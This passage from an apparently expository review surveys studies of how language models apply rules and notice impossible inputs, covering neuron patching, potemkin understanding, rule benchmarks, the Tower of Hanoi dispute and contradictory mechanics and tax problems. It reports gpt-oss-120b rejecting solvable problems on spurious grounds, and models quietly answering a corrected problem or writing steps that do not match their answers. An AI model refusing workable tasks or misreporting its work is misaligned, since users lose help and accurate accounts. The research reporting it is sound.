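His main experiment used the 20 two-hop chains mentioned earlier. Each of three small open models could answer about half of them. For each chain that a model could answer, he chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they have when the model answers the question for the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In most chains, the model then answered with the bridge entity. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then looked for pairs of non-overlapping subsets of neurons, each enough by itself to make the model prefer the bridge entity to the correct answer.

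| Model | Chains in which the model now gave the bridge entity | Chains with two separate sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The last column counts only chains in which changing all 12 neurons reversed the model's preference. In these chains, changing a few neurons was usually enough, and sometimes changing just one was. Separate subsets were most common when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, presumably because almost any push toward the other answer was then enough. Yavuz chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data.

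Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passed the usual checks but had nothing to do with the content of the question. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed nothing, because the values were nearly the same whatever the question. The network needed these neurons to work, regardless of which country it was asked about. A comparison with random neurons can't detect this, so he recommends also substituting values from other questions.

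Yavuz cites Méloux and colleagues, who listed every explanation of some very small networks and found that several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues also found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, including one in which no single connection was necessary.

These doubts weaken some claims more than others. Changing 12 neurons and getting "Simba" shows that those neurons can alter the answer, but not that they are the mechanism or that the model would fail without them. It is also a weak test of inference, because the change might simply make the model output the name "Simba" without affecting how it looks up the killer. The California swap is more informative because the new answer is "Sacramento", not "Texas" or "California". To produce it, the rest of the network has to apply the relation "capital of" to the state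 that the researchers inserted. This holds even if other sets of features could have produced the same result.

Redundancy makes negative results harder to interpret. If a network has two routes to "Austin", blocking either may leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher who knew of only one could wrongly conclude that the model never used it. Yavuz's experiment covers at most 11 chains per model, in models with fewer than two billion weights. It also changes neurons only at the last token of the prompt. Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity mostly at an earlier token, so he may have missed the place where the models combined the facts.

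## Language models applying rules with written reasoning

Writing out their steps lets models get around the limits of a single forward pass, but they still make mistakes, even with rules they can state correctly.

### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. But when told to write in that scheme, it produced words that don't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call this kind of failure a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, which were fronts with nothing behind them.

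Their definition is based on how exams work for people. An exam covers only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but this is usually enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant piece of text, such as a possible definition or example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

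if f ∈ F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must have the right concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but has the wrong concept. This can happen if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, in which case an exam written for people is not a valid test of a model.

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task. In classification, a model judges whether an example fits the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme. In generation, it creates an example that meets further conditions, such as a game in which only certain players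 have a dominant strategy. In editing, it changes an example so that it does or doesn't fit, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

These are the shares of wrong answers on concepts the model had defined correctly, for four of the models and for all seven together:

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
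| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates for classification so that guessing, which gets half the questions right, would count as a potemkin rate of 100%. The overall rate they published for classification is 55%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, made the fewest mistakes in classification but tied for the most in editing, so extended reasoning did not reliably prevent these failures.

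One objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same test. The models' mistakes count as potemkins only if no person who could define the concept would make them, and the paper supports this with examples of the mistakes. Some of the labels are also debatable. Behavioural scientists judged whether posts from an online forum where people ask if they are overreacting showed particular biases. Two people who understand the sunk cost fallacy might disagree about such a post.

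A definition may also be too weak a keystone even for people, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection with a simulation in which a model passed the keystone only if it also classified several examples correctly. They then checked whether it could answer all ten further questions about the concept correctly. The longer keystones helped only modestly. But a model that gets 90% of such questions right would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), even if it had the right concept and applied it a little unreliably.

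Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test, in which a model that answers an exam question correctly writes related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers in separate queries. To catch models that approve everything, they also had each model write slightly wrong answers and grade those. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but marked the answer wrong when grading it. Across nine models, the grades were wrong 31% of the time. They call this result a lower bound on potemkins because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But the result counts every kind of error, and an ordinary slip on a hard question doesn't show that a model's concept of a cousin differs from a person's.

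These models are now old. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol still got about 6% of the hardest Korean exam questions described earlier wrong when its prompt included the relevant knowledge. The tests are too different to compare directly, but this suggests that the best current models misapply concepts much less often, though they still do so sometimes.

### Finding five rules among 200

Applying one definition is easier than applying several rules that affect one another. Suppose a shop refunds items within seven days, but not if the customer has opened them, unless they are defective. A model deciding whether to refund an opened, defective item on the fifth day has to find all three rules and work out which takes priority.

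In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of this kind. They took 200 simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and stories, and made each one more complicated in five rounds, for example by adding conditions or exceptions. Each of the test's 96 scenarios requires five of the rules, and applying one rule may require the conclusion of the one before. The model gets the scenario, a question and 200 rules, and must cite the rules it uses in its answer. Another model marks the answer out of 100.

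Of the 11 models tested, GPT-5.5 had the highest average score (53.8) when the five rules came from the same kind of document, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest (50.3) when they came from different kinds. Finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. With rules from the same kind of document, Kimi K2.6 found the largest share of the required rules (72.9%) but scored only 32.5, while GPT-5.5 found 69.2% and scored 53.8.

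About 290 of the 1,056 answers cited all five rules. Most of these still contained mistakes:

| Fault | All answers | Answers citing all five rules |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplied a cited rule | 54.9% | 65.6% |
| Mishandled an exception or conflict | 69.5% | 57.0% |
| Failed to carry conclusions through dependent steps | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Gave a faulty final answer | 64.2% | 66.3% |

Misapplied rules are more common in the right-hand column, perhaps because an answer that cites more rules has more chances to get one wrong. Average marks fell as the longest chain of dependent steps in a scenario grew, from 68.1 for two steps to 40.0 for three and 31.2 for four. Scenarios in which one conclusion fed into several later steps were no harder than the others.

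Much of the difficulty remained even when a model did not have to search for the relevant rules. MiniMax-M2.7's average mark was 25.4 with 200 rules in the prompt and only 40.5 with just the five it needed.

The marking scheme probably exaggerates how much trouble the models have with steps that depend on earlier ones. It awards 18 points, all or nothing, for following the chain of steps in a reference solution, and the models earned only 14.2% of these points on average. A model that reached the right conclusion by a different route, or left out an obvious step, could lose all 18. But the models also earned only 36.3% of the points for the final answer, so strict marking of the steps can't fully explain the low scores.

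It is also hard to tell what a good score would be. A language model wrote the scenarios and reference solutions, and the rules had become convoluted after five rounds of changes. People checked the questions and some of the marks, but Yu and colleagues do not report how well people do on the test. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning wherever they could, though the models could still explain their reasoning in their answers. The test therefore measures how well models apply rules with a moderate amount of writing, rather than with all the reasoning they can do.

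### Short deductions and a logic solver

Extended reasoning helps a lot with simple deductions. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested leading models from three dates on up to 300 true-or-false problems from PrOntoQA, a program that generates logic questions. The problems took one to three steps and included irrelevant statements. Their premises contradicted real-world facts, so the models could not answer from memory.

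With an ordinary prompt, the models from December 2023 usually wrote just "True" or "False", and did worst. Those from September 2024 mostly wrote out their reasoning without being told to, using about 100 times as many tokens. By June 2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were trained to reason before answering, were nearly perfect. McGinness and Baumgartner attribute most of the improvement between 2023 and 2024 to written reasoning, because telling the 2023 models to reason step by step had much the same effect.

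In the same study, small models combined with a conventional program called Z3 reached almost the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computation that DeepSeek-R1 needed. The models, which had fewer than 15 billion weights, translated each problem into a standard logical form, and Z3 worked out whether the conclusion followed in a few thousandths of a second. Here the language model only has to encode the rules correctly, and Z3 derives the consequences.

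### Following a procedure as the problem grows

Success on short problems doesn't settle what a model will do on longer ones. The philosopher Saul Kripke made a general version of this point with an invented operation called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Kripke's function "quus" gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their past answers can't show whether they meant addition or quus by "plus", and so whether they should answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 plus 57. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply this argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They recommend testing whether a model keeps applying the same rule as the problems get larger, and ran several such tests.

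In one test, Llama 3.1 70B had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt also told it to assume that the answer was yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. These instructions improved accuracy on short and moderately long sequences, but accuracy collapsed as the sequences grew. In a related experiment, small transformers learned to write down after each number whether all the numbers so far were positive. They were accurate on longer sequences than transformers trained only on the answers, but they also failed when the sequences became long enough.

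Another test shows more clearly what goes wrong, because the model had to write out every step. The prompt gave the column-by-column procedure that children learn for adding two numbers. Each step adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, puts the last digit of the sum at the front of the output, and removes the digits just added. For 95 + 17, the first step produces a 2 and carries 1, the second produces a 1 and carries 1, and the final carry gives 112.

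Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers, but only 39 with 35-digit numbers. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82 to none. Even the correct sums were often not the result of the procedure. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct set of steps. This is what it wrote for 55,900 + 40,560:

| A | B | Correct carry and output | Qwen3-32B's carry and output |
|---|---|---|---|
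| 55900 | 40560 | 0, none yet | 0, none yet |
| 5590 | 4056 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 559 | 405 | 0, 60 | 0, 00 |
| 55 | 40 | 1, 460 | 0, 000 |
| 5 | 4 | 0, 6460 | 0, 0000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 96460 | 0, 00000 |

Qwen3-32B shortened A and B correctly but added a zero to the output every time. It then wrote an extra step with a carry of 1, which would make the sum 100,000, yet it gave the right answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps. It must have got the others another way, most likely by latent reasoning. Written steps therefore don't always show how a model reached its answer.

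Even so, the prompt with the procedure helped Qwen3-32B. With 35-digit numbers, it scored 39% with the procedure, 26% when it had to give the sum directly, and 14% when it had to work step by step in its own way. Copying out A and B as they got shorter may have helped it line up the digits. The other models almost always did better without the procedure.

Llama 3.1 8B benefited far more from writing intermediate results when the procedures were short. Barman and colleagues gave it numbered instructions with up to five operations, such as adding, doubling and squaring. It was right 27.5% of the time when it had to give only the final number, and 97.2% of the time when it also had to write the intermediate results. It could do the individual operations almost perfectly in both cases, so writing the results down helped it combine them.

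Barman and colleagues tested separately whether models can find a formula and whether they can apply it. The models wrote a general formula for each word problem, then applied their own formula to new numbers. In one problem, someone collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so the formula for daily earnings is (a − b − c)d. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It applied 181 of these correctly with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits. The formulas were the same in both cases, so the extra mistakes came from the arithmetic.

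All of these models are modest by current standards, and the Qwen3 models had extended reasoning turned off. The results show that stating a procedure doesn't guarantee that a model will carry it out, but they leave open how far a leading model with extended reasoning could get.

### A long chain with a constant answer

Long chains of logical rules seem to cause much less trouble. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 models that can run on a home computer. Each prompt listed up to 128 rules such as "If X₀ then X₁", with random labels, then stated the first fact and asked whether the last one was true. Most of the models were right every time, even with 128 steps. They also did well when a four-step chain was mixed with irrelevant rules.

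But the correct answer to all these questions was "True", so a model could get a perfect score without following the rules by always answering "True". There is good reason to suspect that the seven instruction-following models did this. They could write at most 128 tokens, too few to spell out 128 steps. When the researchers added a contradictory premise and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct, these models usually still answered "True".

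Some models that reasoned at length did worse. DeepSeek-R1 14B got 85% of the longest chains right, and only 65% of the short chains when there were 64 irrelevant rules. It may have made mistakes because it was trying to follow the rules, while a model that always said "True" would have got every answer right. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs a balance of correct answers. Pairing each chain with a copy that lacks one link would provide this, since the last fact would not follow from the copy.

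### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that reasoning models fail on larger problems. The researchers gave models gradually harder puzzles and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain level of difficulty. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy still collapsed when the researchers gave the models the algorithm for solving it, so the models seemed unable to carry out a procedure even when they didn't have to discover it.

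Critics replied that part of the collapse came from the test. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for 15. If each move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000. A model that can't write that much will fail however well it understands the algorithm. In the study's river-crossing puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Some of these puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs can't cross with a boat that holds three, so any model would fail them if the test required a list of moves.

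The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, but it doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution. Length can explain failures with 15 disks but not with eight, and it can't explain an illegal move near the start. Shojaee and colleagues maintain that the models' accuracy collapsed even with enough tokens available.

Their interpretation has another weakness, because a solution counts as correct only if every move is right. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete the ten-disk puzzle only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36), and the 15-disk puzzle almost never. The rate of complete solutions can therefore collapse suddenly even if the model follows the algorithm almost perfectly. Checking where the first wrong move occurs would be more informative than counting complete solutions.

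### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also give the right answer by using a different rule from the one being tested. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for this in ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles modelled on the ARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three models to state the rule as well as produce the grid, and compared them with people from an earlier study.

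| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | 73% | About 7% |

The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude took the least common numbers, sorted them, and picked the second smallest. Both rules give 5 for a row numbered 2, 5, 8, but for a row numbered 5, 2, 8, the intended rule gives 2 and Claude's gives 5. Claude's rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer in the test, but it depended on the numbers that the designers had arbitrarily assigned to the colours.

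A few examples can fit many rules, as they do with plus and quus, so it would be unfair to call this a failed inference. The comparison with people is also uncertain, because people saw coloured pictures and so had no numbers to sort, and because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the figure for people would be about 26%, close to that for o3. Still, a model that uses unintended rules will give wrong answers in new cases where those rules differ from the intended ones, and its score on the puzzles doesn't reveal this.

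When the models received the puzzles as images, the pattern reversed, and they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models may have failed to apply rules they knew, but they also had trouble telling how large the grids were, and a model that misreads a grid can apply the right rule and still get the wrong result.

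### Inferring rules from examples

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, offer better evidence that models can both infer a rule and apply it. They adapted an experiment in which people learn a made-up adjective such as "wudsy". The learner sees small sets of objects that differ in size, colour and shape, says which are wudsy, and then finds out the correct answers. In all there are about 75 objects for each of 112 rules. Some rules need only "and", "or" and "not", such as "blue or small". Others compare objects within a set, such as "the same shape as a yellow object". These are the accuracies on the last quarter of the objects, when the learner has had the most practice:

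| Learner | Rules about single objects | Rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |

Both models matched or exceeded people on the simpler rules, and Gemma 7B came close to human performance on the harder ones. Loo and colleagues conclude from this result and three other experiments that language models predict human behaviour on the task at least as well as the best previous models, which had logical operators built in.

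They also asked GPT-4 to state its rule before it labelled each set. On the simpler rules, 96.3% of its labels agreed with the rule it had just stated, which is almost the opposite of potemkin understanding. GPT-4o disagreed with itself far more often when Mancoridis and colleagues had it judge its own examples in a separate query. The difference may be partly because GPT-4 stated and used the rule in a single reply, so the rule was in the text as it chose the labels.

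GPT-4 was less successful at finding the exact rule. Its final rule was equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the simpler rules and for none of those that compare objects. A program with built-in logical operators found an equivalent rule for 82.4% and 22.7%. In one case, the true rule was that an object counted if it was blue or was not a circle. GPT-4 chose "rectangle or triangle", which agreed with 93% of the labels it had seen but wrongly excluded blue circles. People may well have made similar approximations, but there are no usable records of the rules they had in mind.

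GPT-4 is very old, and recent models have done far better on a harder test of discovering rules. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without giving it the rules or the goal. The model has to learn what its actions do by trying them, then use what it learns to reach the goal. People can solve all the environments. According to the Foundation, the best score by a leading model at the time of release was 0.50%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments.

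This is strong evidence that language models can infer and use unfamiliar rules. To succeed, a model has to keep applying what it has learned over a series of moves, not just recite a definition. But the benchmark doesn't require the model to state the rules, so a high score doesn't show whether it found the intended ones or others that worked well enough. A low score is just as hard to interpret, since the model may have explored badly, failed to retain what it observed, or failed to work out what its observations implied.

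Memory seems to matter a lot. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Asking models to state each environment's rules and predict the effects of moves they haven't tried would help separate memory from inference.

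## Noticing inputs that the rules forbid

Anomaly detection is the task of picking out inputs that are unusual or can't be right, such as a fraudulent payment or a reading from a broken sensor. Many detectors use past data to estimate how probable an input x is, and flag it if

p(x) < t

where t is a chosen threshold. This catches inputs that are rare or look odd. Other inputs look ordinary but contradict a rule. A bank statement might show an opening balance of $500, deposits of $200 and $150, a withdrawal of $100 and a closing balance of $850. Every figure is a common one, and the mistake appears only to someone who does the sum and gets $750. Conversely, a lottery winner's deposit of $4 million is extremely rare but breaks no rule of arithmetic.

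An observation is impossible if it contradicts a consequence of the rules and the other facts. "Ann is not an elpit", in the opening example, was such an observation. If a model never derives the consequence, it has nothing for the observation to contradict. A model can miss an impossible observation because it lacks the rule, doesn't derive the consequence, or derives the consequence but doesn't report the conflict.

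### Normal parts in the wrong combination

In 2022 Paul Bergmann and colleagues published MVTec LOCO, an industrial inspection dataset that separates odd appearance from broken rules. It contains photographs of five kinds of product or package. Detectors train only on normal images and then have to flag two kinds of fault. Structural anomalies are damage such as scratches, dents and contamination. Logical anomalies are normal parts in the wrong number, place or combination. For example, a normal bag of hardware holds two washers, two nuts, one long screw and one short one, so a bag with two long screws is faulty even if every part is undamaged.

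In another category, the fruit pictured on a bottle's label has to match the juice inside. A detector that compares each small patch of an image with patches from normal images can find a tear in the label. But it may not flag a cherry label on a bottle of orange juice, because the label and the juice each appear in many normal images. A detector has to relate the two parts of the image to find this fault.

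The detector has to learn the regularity from normal examples, without being given the rule in words, like the networks that learned Othello from lists of moves. A high score on logical anomalies is therefore weak evidence of deduction. If all normal bags look much alike, a third screw makes the whole image unusual, and the detector can flag it without counting the screws.

A better test would use new cases that the rule allows. Suppose the normal bags used for training hold one to four screws and an equal number of nuts. A detector that has learned that the numbers must match should accept five screws with five nuts and reject five screws with four nuts. A detector that relies on familiar appearance would probably treat both bags as anomalies.

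### Impossible problems and their solvable twins

Engineering problems allow a stricter test because a calculation can prove that an input is impossible. In October 2026 Yang and Wang reported testing 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, including the beam with the contradictory gauge reading described earlier. Each pair consists of a solvable problem and a copy with one change that makes it impossible.

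The beam is 7.8 m long and rests on a bed that can only push. It carries loads of 130 kN at 3.7 m from the left end and 510 kN at 6.2 m. If w(x) is the downward movement of the beam at distance x from the left end, then

EI w″″ + k w H(w) = P₁δ(x − 3.7) + P₂δ(x − 6.2)

Here EI is the beam's stiffness, w″″ is the fourth derivative of w, k is the stiffness of the bed, P₁ and P₂ are the loads, and each δ places a load at a single point. H(w) is 1 where the beam presses into the bed and 0 where the beam has lifted off and the bed exerts no force.

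A rough check gives the direction of movement without solving the equation. The loads balance at (130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2)/640 ≈ 5.69 m. A perfectly rigid beam would stay in full contact with the bed only if this point were in its middle third, between 2.6 and 5.2 m. The point is to the right of that range, so the left end should rise. In the full solution, which includes bending, the left 2.15 m of the beam lifts off the bed and its end rises 3.49 mm.

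The gauge at that end reads 3.49 mm upward in the solvable version and 2.84 mm downward in the impossible one. One would expect a loaded beam to move down slightly, so the second reading looks normal to anyone who hasn't worked out that this end lifts.

The other four designs are a beam carrying more than its collapse load, a disk spinning faster than its burst speed, a curved strip too shallow to snap from one shape to another, and a disk said to still grip its shaft after a spin test has loosened it. There are six pairs of each design. Yang and Wang computed every answer by two independent methods and required the results to agree to one part in a million. The prompts contained no warning that a problem might be flawed. A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if it withheld a required answer.

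The table also gives scores on 25 separate, ordinary problems from the same five families.

| Model | Ordinary problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) | Solvable twins rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 29 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 0 |
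| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Models that solve more ordinary problems tend to reject more impossible ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But Opus 4.8 solved more ordinary problems than GPT-5.5 and rejected only a quarter as many impossible ones. Weak mechanics doesn't explain this, since Opus 4.8 solved the valid version in 25 of the 30 pairs but rejected the impossible version in only five of those 25. GPT-5.5 solved the valid version in 18 pairs and rejected the impossible version in 16 of those.

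The last column checks for models that refuse too readily. gpt-oss-120b rejected ten flawed problems, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand, and it rejected even more of the solvable problems. The other 13 models named the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 then answered a corrected problem. Eight of these disregarded the gauge reading and gave the solution for a beam with its end lifted. Two replaced an impossible load with the largest one the beam could carry, and one treated the supposedly tight disk as loose. In the remaining reply, Opus 5 used the impossible load and gave a result that fits no state of the beam.

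Ignoring a bad gauge is often sensible, as long as the user finds out. The answer form had a field for explaining the answer, but five of the 11 replies mentioned the correction only in the surrounding prose, where software reading the form would miss it.

### What the answer form allows

When a model corrects a flawed problem and answers the corrected version well, neither "solved" nor "cannot solve" describes the result. Yang and Wang therefore repeated the test on four models with a different form, which offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The new form did not tell the models to check the problem. The table compares this form with new runs of the original one. Sonnet 5's figures cover only 16 pairs because the researchers reached a usage limit.

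| Model | Impossible problems rejected, original form → new form | Solvable twins solved, original form → new form |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

Besides giving the models a better word, the new form probably prompted Opus 4.8 to look for flaws by listing possible defects. In the first round of tests, when Opus 4.8 failed to reject an impossible problem, its reply usually didn't mention the flaw. However, three of the models solved fewer of the valid problems with the new form. Sonnet 5.5 rejected three more impossible problems but got both versions right in 25 pairs, down from 26.

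With the original form, Opus 5 rejected only 12 of the 30 impossible problems, which is surprisingly low. In three runs about a day earlier, with the same prompts, it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them. It still solved almost all the valid twins in the later run. Anthropic may have changed the model it was serving, or the model may vary more than three runs could show. Either way, one run is not enough to establish how reliably a model rejects impossible problems.

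### Solving a tax case and checking it

The mechanics problems require a long calculation to expose the flaw. Some contradictions take only one step to find, and models still compute an answer despite them. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, September 2026) started with 91 cases that ask how much US federal income tax someone owes. In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob earned nothing, and they filed separately, which makes Alice's tax $6,621. The researchers added the sentence "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017" without removing the statement that they filed separately.

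They made 108 contradictory cases like this one and 78 others that lacked a necessary number, such as Alice's income. Each model received the law and the case, and had to return either a dollar amount or "null" if the facts did not determine one. In a separate request, the same model had only to judge whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. These are the results for the four models that got at least 89% of the original cases right, to within 10% of the correct tax:

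| Model | Missing number: returned null | Contradiction: returned null | Contradiction: gave the original answer | Contradiction: flagged when asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 64.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |

The models could evidently detect most of the contradictions, but they rarely declined to answer because of them. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number stops the calculation, whereas two conflicting facts leave the model with a usable value at every step. The model may use one of the facts and continue.

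The test can't show whether the models noticed the contradiction while solving. The form had no room for comments, and the researchers did not see the models' reasoning. A model that recognised the contradiction and chose the more plausible statement would look the same as one that overlooked it. The study also removed only numbers and contradicted only categories, such as marital status, so the type of fact may explain part of the difference between missing and contradictory information.

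When asked to check, the four models flagged 95% to 97% of conflicts over filing status, 78% to 83% of those over marital status, and only 30% to 59% of those over the number of dependents. A case with the last kind of conflict might describe a taxpayer who has a child but no dependents. To tell whether that is a contradiction, the model has to apply the tax rules on age, residence and support. Those rules may show that the child isn't a dependent, so some of the apparent misses are correct.

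Sadowski and Chudziak also used the second request as a safeguard, withholding the answer whenever the model reported a contradiction. For the four accurate models, this raised the share of contradictory cases left unanswered to between 77% and 83%, and lowered accuracy on the original cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. Running the solving request three times and checking for disagreements found only 11% to 35% of the contradictions, though most of the models ran at a setting that keeps their answers nearly constant.

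When contradictions are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most warnings wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tax cases contain a contradiction. A checker that flags 80% of contradictory cases and 5% of sound ones flags 16 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980, so only about a quarter of its warnings are right. If it instead flags 0.7% of sound cases, which was Qwen3.7-Plus's rate, about 70% of its warnings are right.

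### Models that never answer "contradiction"

Some models miss contradictions even when asked about them directly. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked 18 small models (0.5 to 9 billion weights) whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. Twelve of the models identified fewer than 1% of the contradictions, including seven that identified none.

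Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one of the seven, accepted the valid inference that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice, but also the invalid one that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. It got over 99% of the valid inferences right because it labeled everything valid, so that score is not evidence of inference either.

Part of the test is questionable. Yuan and Vlachos count "A is next to C" as contradicting "A is next to B" and "B is next to C". It doesn't follow from those two statements, but it doesn't contradict them either, because three people standing in a triangle can all be next to one another. The marriage examples are sound, and the model missed all 2,869 of them.

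The researchers then tried to correct the model by adding a fixed vector, computed from the difference between successful and failed cases, to its activations in a late layer. Applying it to the contradictions raised accuracy on them to 100%. But applying it to valid inferences cut accuracy on those from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called many of them contradictions. The change had made that answer more likely without improving the model's ability to tell when it was correct. A test of any supposed improvement in spotting anomalies therefore has to include normal inputs.

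### Recognising a gap and declining to answer

A question may also lack a fact that it needs. "A train travels at a steady speed for three hours. How far does it go?" contains no contradiction, but its premises don't determine one answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, separate noticing such a gap from acting on it. They had a language model read other models' written reasoning to see whether it recognised that something was missing, and checked samples of these judgements by hand. They then calculated

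P(abstain | detect) = (replies that detect the gap and abstain) / (replies that detect the gap)

A model abstains when it avoids committing to an answer, for instance by saying that more information is needed. In a sample of 200 abstentions, the reasoning always noted the missing information first, so the researchers estimate how often a model abstains after noting the gap by dividing the overall abstention rate by the detection rate. For one model based on DeepSeek-R1, this gives 18.6%/45.3%, or 41%, which means it still gave a definite answer more than half the time after noting that information was missing.

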